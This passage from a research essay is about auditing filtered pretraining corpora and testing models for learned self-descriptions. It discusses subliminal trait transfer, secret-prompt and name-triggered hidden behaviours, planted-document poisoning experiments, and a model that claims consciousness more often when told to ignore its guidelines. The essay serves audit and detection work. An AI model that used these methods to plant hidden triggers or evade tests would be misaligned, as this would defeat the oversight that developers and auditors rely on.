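An audit report should give the residual count, the residual fraction, the corpus size and the filter's estimated recall together. Suppose an auditor reads 30,000 random documents from each of two filtered corpora and finds three target documents in each sample that the filter missed. In a separate sample of each corpus's unfiltered text, the filter removed 297 of 300 target documents.

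| | Smaller corpus | Larger corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Documents after filtering | 1 billion | 10 billion |
| Estimated residual fraction | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Estimated residual count | 100,000 | 1 million |
| 95% upper bound on the count | 258,000 | 2.6 million |
| Estimated recall | 99% | 99% |
| 95% lower bound on recall | 97.4% | 97.4% |

A report should include the count as well as the fraction and the recall, because the two corpora look identical on the fraction and recall alone. The count alone would not show that the filter worked equally well on both. The report should also include the bounds, because otherwise a developer with a budget of 200,000 could claim that the smaller corpus meets it.

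The report should also define a residual document, give the number of tokens in such documents, and count self-description separately from other AI discourse. It should give how often each part of the corpus appears in training and at what stage. If a language model labelled the documents, the report should include how many residual documents the model typically misses and how the auditor measured that.

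Publishing the figures together also lets readers check them against each other. Dividing the residual count by the share of targets that the filter missed gives the number of targets before filtering. For the smaller corpus, that is 100,000 / 0.01, or ten million, which is 1% of the documents. If a developer reported 1,000 residual documents and the same 99% recall, the unfiltered corpus would have contained only 100,000 documents about AI, or 0.01%. That share is hard to believe for a recent web crawl, so either the filter's recall on web text is much higher than 99%, or the auditor has missed most of the remaining targets.

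## Testing the trained model

Even if an auditor read every document in a restricted corpus and found nothing about AI systems, the trained model could still describe itself in a way the developer wanted to prevent. The description might have come from post-training or from the test prompt. A model can also learn a trait from text in which no reader would notice it.

### Traits without a visible source

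The best-known case is subliminal learning, the effect behind the German answers in *Homeopathic Learning*. Cloud and colleagues discovered it when they told a model, the teacher, to love a certain animal and fine-tuned a fresh copy, the student, on the teacher's number lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often named the teacher's, even though an exact count of training documents about that animal would have been zero. According to *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), such students also mention the animal in everyday answers, although human readers and language-model judges find little or no trace of it in the training data.

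Subliminal learning is fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, reproduced it with LoRA, which freezes a model's parameters and trains a small add-on. The effect faded when the add-on was too small or too large, and it disappeared when they trained all the parameters, as pretraining does. It is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model, though *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that it can cross between models if the teacher answers a broad range of questions. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that the usual method worked in only one of four models. The method failed for the claim "AI is superior to humans", which is closer to a self-description than a fondness for owls is.

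Subliminal learning is therefore probably a minor risk when pretraining on web text. It could matter more if a developer fine-tunes a restricted model on answers from a chatbot built on the same base model, even if those answers contain only arithmetic.

In pretraining, a model can learn a response that its corpus doesn't contain. Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Soldier*, wanted to let dataset owners detect whether someone had trained a model on their data. They trained models with 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters to answer a secret prompt with a secret response. That sequence appeared nowhere in the training data, so a search for it would have found nothing. The texts they made to teach it took up less than 0.005% of the tokens. For the largest model, that is under 500,000 tokens, roughly as many as in Souly and colleagues' 250 gibberish documents. However, the texts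 looked like strings of random words, and an ordinary quality classifier flagged all of them.

Text about people may be a more common source, and a filter for text about AI leaves all of it in place. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026), researchers trained models to react as an ordinary person talking with a counsellor. When they tested the models without that role and as a standard assistant, the belief behind the reactions remained at 44% to 88% of its original strength.

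### Planting harmless self-descriptions

A developer still can't determine from this how many ordinary self-descriptions are too many. Finding out would take an experiment that varies their number, and Wei, Godbole and colleagues have already published much of the design in *Hubble* (2025). They pretrained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. They inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into the training data up to 256 times each, and for every model they trained a matching one without the insertions.

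The experiment begins with a harmless self-description that no model would give by chance. The planted documents could feature a question-answering machine that calls itself a lantern. Half of the runs would use "compass" instead, so that each word serves as the control for the other. *Social Priors* used a similar design, comparing four sets of documents that covered the same 1,625 scenarios and differed only in the motives they gave to AI users.

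The next step uses 5,000 differently worded documents, such as forum posts, interviews and help pages. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) instructs the writing model to treat the described behaviour as an established fact, use each genre's normal vocabulary and avoid repeating telltale phrases. Variety probably makes the test stronger. Wei and colleagues found that, after many repetitions, their larger model was better at recalling personal details from a name alone if it had trained on paraphrases instead of exact copies.

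The researchers then prepare two restricted corpora, say of 20 million and 400 million documents, the smaller a random subset of the larger. They remove any document that already contains the planted claim. Wei and colleagues deleted 7,540 documents for this reason. Then the researchers add 0, 50, 100, 250, 1,000 or 5,000 planted documents at random positions throughout training. The positions can affect the result, since Wei and colleagues found that text inserted only in the first quarter of training left no lasting memory, while text inserted only in the last quarter left a stronger memory than text spread evenly.

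Finally, they train models that differ only in dose, corpus and model size. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on both corpora isolates the effect of corpus size. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on the larger corpus represents a developer who scales up model and data together. They train each of these three combinations at six doses, with three runs per dose, for a total of 54 models.

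Wei and colleagues avoided such numbers by putting many texts into each run and randomly deciding how often each would appear. The lantern's home town could appear in 50 documents and its favourite number in 250, so one model would cover several doses. But this design can't measure how many documents it takes for a model to call itself a lantern, since every document teaches that. The facts might also reinforce each other. Wei and colleagues checked for such interference by training three models, each on one kind of inserted text, and found very little. But their texts were unrelated, whereas the lantern documents would all describe the same speaker.

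### Reading the curves

The result is a dose-response curve for each corpus. The invented percentages in the table below show how often a model calls itself a lantern when asked what it is. For the mixture, the larger corpus is assumed to need about 4.5 times as many documents for the same effect.

| Planted documents | Smaller corpus | Larger corpus, count rule | Larger corpus, fraction rule | Larger corpus, mixture |
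|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 50 | 2% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 5% | 5% | 0% | 1% |
| 250 | 20% | 20% | 0% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 60% | 2% | 18% |
| 5,000 | 80% | 80% | 20% | 61% |

Under the count rule, the curves coincide. Under the fraction rule, the larger corpus needs 20 times as many documents, so 1,000 have the effect that 50 have in the smaller one, and 5,000 have the effect of 250. Anything in between is a mixture. If the corpus grows by a factor *R* and the required number of documents grows by a factor *S*, the exponent *g* for a shrinking percentage limit is

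*g* = 1 − ln *S* / ln *R*

For the mixture in the table, *g* is about 0.5.

The curves could also begin to rise at the same dose but level off at different heights. That would suggest that a fixed number of documents is enough to start the effect, while competing documents, whose number grows with the corpus, limit its strength.

These doses are too far apart to locate the threshold of a behaviour that appears suddenly. If the behaviour is absent at 250 documents and complete at 1,000 in both corpora, the two thresholds could still differ by a factor of almost four, and *g* could be anything from about 0.54 upwards. Testing the models repeatedly during training would narrow both ranges, because it would show how many planted documents each model had trained on when the behaviour began.

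The fraction of the training data probably matters for memorising exact wording. Wei and colleagues found on nearly all their tests that models trained on the larger corpus memorised text less strongly from the same number of copies, and they recommend diluting sensitive text with more data. This agrees with the forgetting that Bordt and colleagues observed, since the larger corpus was well beyond the Chinchilla-optimal amount for both model sizes. A habit of self-description may last longer than a memorised passage, so it needs its own experiment. Repeating that experiment with a lightly filtered corpus would also be useful, because other text can weaken a planted habit or, as in *Homeopathic Learning*, strengthen it.

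### Asking the model what it is

The same tests would work on a production model. The simplest is to ask the model open questions about what it is and read the answers. A good set includes questions in several wordings, unfinished sentences for the model to complete, and requests for a diary entry, all written without telling the model what to say.

Testing should also include questions about things other than the model. Šekrst asked the finished OLMo assistant what it was like to be a toaster, and 8 of its 25 answers still counted as the kind of denial it gives about itself. Some of what looks like self-description may just be a habitual response to a type of question.

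A clean result means little unless the test can detect self-description in a model that does it. This is one reason to train an unfiltered twin, as Tice and colleagues did for their forced-choice test. The OLMo base model spoke as an AI in only 0.8% of its answers to plain questions. At that rate, an unfiltered model has a 13% chance of giving 250 clean answers in a row. Lowering that chance to 5% takes about 375 answers, so a filtered model that passes a shorter test may be no different from its twin.

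Models' answers about themselves also don't reliably predict their behaviour. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models how often they would do things such as giving up a correct answer under pressure, then measured how often they did. The correlation between the two was 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the models could see the exact test questions, but asking them about "capable AI agents in general" instead of themselves gave 0.28. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models mostly answer from a general theory of AI assistants, with a bias in their own favour.

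That theory presumably comes from text about AI, so a model trained on a restricted corpus might not have it. Questions about AI systems in general provide a useful comparison. If a model's output describes both itself and every other machine that answers questions as a lantern, the model may have learned a fact about machines without learning anything specific to itself.

Some tests measure a model's behavior instead of asking it for a description. In one from *Social Priors*, a model had ten dollars and could send some of it to another player, who might return a share. Models trained on documents about exploitative AI users sent an average of $0.08 to a person with a record of giving little back. They sent $7.19 to a random device with the same record, so the distrust was directed at people. A similar test for an invented self-description could use a task on which a model that describes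 itself as a lantern should behave differently from one that describes itself as a compass.

### Comparing probabilities

A model may have learned a description without ever giving it in an answer. The probability the model assigns to the description can show this earlier than its answers do. In one of Wei and colleagues' models, four copies of a Wikipedia passage measurably raised its probability, but the model didn't begin to reproduce such passages word for word until there were 16 copies.

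A raw probability also reflects ordinary English. In Dolma, "I don't have time" is 125 times as common as "I don't have feelings", so a low probability for "feelings" says little about what a model has learned about AI. The fix is to compare the planted claim with its matched control, then subtract the same difference in a model that trained on no planted documents:

*D* = [ln *P*(lantern) − ln *P*(compass)] in the planted model − [ln *P*(lantern) − ln *P*(compass)] in the clean model

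If *D* is about 0.7, the planted documents have doubled the odds of "lantern" relative to "compass". Testers can make the same comparison for claims that were never planted, such as "I am an AI", by putting the filtered model in the first bracket and its unfiltered counterpart in the second.

Test results can also depend on the direction of the question. Wei and colleagues inserted chats into the training data in which each username was paired with a personality. When they gave a model a username and ten personalities to choose from, it did hardly better than chance, but when they gave it a personality and ten usernames, it chose correctly up to 34% of the time. Someone who ran only the first test would have concluded that the model had learned nothing. Wei and colleagues therefore treat every such result as a lower bound on what the model has learned.

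### Brief fine-tuning

A description's effect may also be too weak for any of these tests to detect but return quickly with a little more training. To check, testers can fine-tune the model on a few dozen conversations in which it calls itself a lantern, then ask about its home town, which appeared only in the pretraining documents. If it answers correctly and a clean model with the same fine-tuning doesn't, the first model had retained information from those documents.

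No published study seems to have done this for self-description. The nearest example is the bird-name experiment in *Homeopathic Learning*, where most of the models' 19th-century persona must have come from earlier training. Tests of filtered knowledge use a similar idea. For example, Glarou and Jaggi measured how much medical text a model needed to recover its medical ability.

The clean model is essential here because fine-tuning can create a belief as well as uncover one. The amount of fine-tuning should also be small and fixed in advance, since any model will eventually learn the description.

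### Before and after post-training

Post-training can hide what a model learned earlier, or fail to bring it out. The values that Minder and colleagues instilled during pretraining appeared only after matching post-training, so testing only the assistant could miss a description that other post-training would reveal. Testing only the base model would miss whatever post-training adds.

Šekrst's results for OLMo show how much can change between training stages. The table gives the share of each kind of answer. The finished model had gone through one more round of training after being trained on the answer pairs.

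| Answers | Base model | After example conversations | After answer pairs | Finished assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person statements about being an AI | 1.8% | 31.1% | 33.5% | 33.8% |
| Claims of an inner life, when asked plainly | 30.0% | 25.2% | 12.4% | 8.0% |
| Denials, after a prompt that says it has none | 53.6% | 96.0% | 92.0% | 92.0% |

Claims of an inner life fell from 30% to 8% with the usual chat markers, but without them the finished assistant made such claims in 32.4% of its answers, about as often as the base model. When told to ignore its guidelines, it claimed to be conscious 76% of the time, up from 12% after training on the example conversations. Because later training made the claim rarer in response to one prompt and much more common in response to another, testers need to give the same prompts at every stage, with and without the chat format.

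### How far a clean result reaches

If a description appears in none of *m* answers to randomly chosen prompts, the rule of three puts its rate at no more than about 3/*m*. For 3,000 clean answers, that is 0.1%, which could still mean 1,000 cases in a million conversations. The bound applies only to the kind of prompts the testers drew from. If they got their 3,000 answers by asking ten questions 300 times each, it covers only those ten questions.

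This limitation is serious when a behavior depends on a trigger. The model that answered Michael in German never did so for anyone else. If the right name comes up in one conversation in 100,000, a random sample of 3,000 conversations has a 97% chance of missing it. Testers could try a long list of names, but a trigger can also be a date, a format or a meaningless phrase. Bouaziz and colleagues used secret prompts that were 256 tokens long, with 49,136 possible tokens in each position, which allows about 10^1201 different prompts.

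An ordinary instruction, such as the one that tells a chatbot its name, can also act as a trigger. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on number lists from a teacher model that favoured wolves, with an instruction that called the model being trained ChatGPT. Under the same instruction, the trained model named wolves in up to 97.9% of its answers about favourite animals. When the instruction called it Qwen, it named wolves in 0.9% of them.

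An instruction that might bring out a hidden description can also supply one. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* reports that the most effective prompt containing a belief shifted the choices of all ten models by 6.7 to 21.4 percentage points, without any training. The opening instruction in Tice and colleagues' forced-choice test would likewise tell even a perfectly restricted model that it is an AI.

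Testers can deal with much of this by giving the clean model the same prompts. If both models call themselves an AI after an instruction that says so, the answer came from the instruction. If only the model with planted documents adds that it is a lantern, the documents must have contributed. For a production model, the closest substitute for a clean version is a smaller model trained on a more thoroughly checked corpus, but the difference in size makes the comparison less reliable.

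### Using audits and tests together

Corpus audits and behavioural checks tend to fail in different places, as the next table shows.

| What shaped the model | Corpus audit | Behavioural check |
|---|---|---|
| Known phrases in a few documents | A phrase search finds every copy | May miss a weak effect |
| Self-description in unfamiliar words | Filters and labellers often miss it | Open questions can bring it out |
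| Number lists from a model with a trait | Readers see only numbers | Can reveal the trait if the prompts resemble the training |
| Specially made nonsense text | A quality classifier can flag it | Finds nothing without the secret prompt |
| Post-training conversations | Finds it only if the audit includes them | Tests at each stage show when it appeared |

Auditors and testers can also use each other's findings. If a model unexpectedly generates the claim that it lives in a server room in Norway, auditors can search the corpus for server rooms and Norway, even if the blocklist contains neither. If auditors find 300 copies of an odd disclaimer, testers can run checks they probably wouldn't have thought to run otherwise, such as starting prompts with its opening words or comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the disclaimer and to a rewritten version.

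Both reading the data and testing the model would miss some effects. An auditor reading the number lists for Michael would find no German in them, and a tester who never mentioned Michael would get only English answers. The best clue is where the data came from. The developer's records might show that another model wrote the lists under an instruction to answer in German, though the lists themselves do not. An auditor who knows that a model generated part of the data can ask for that model's instructions and test the student under the same prompts and names.
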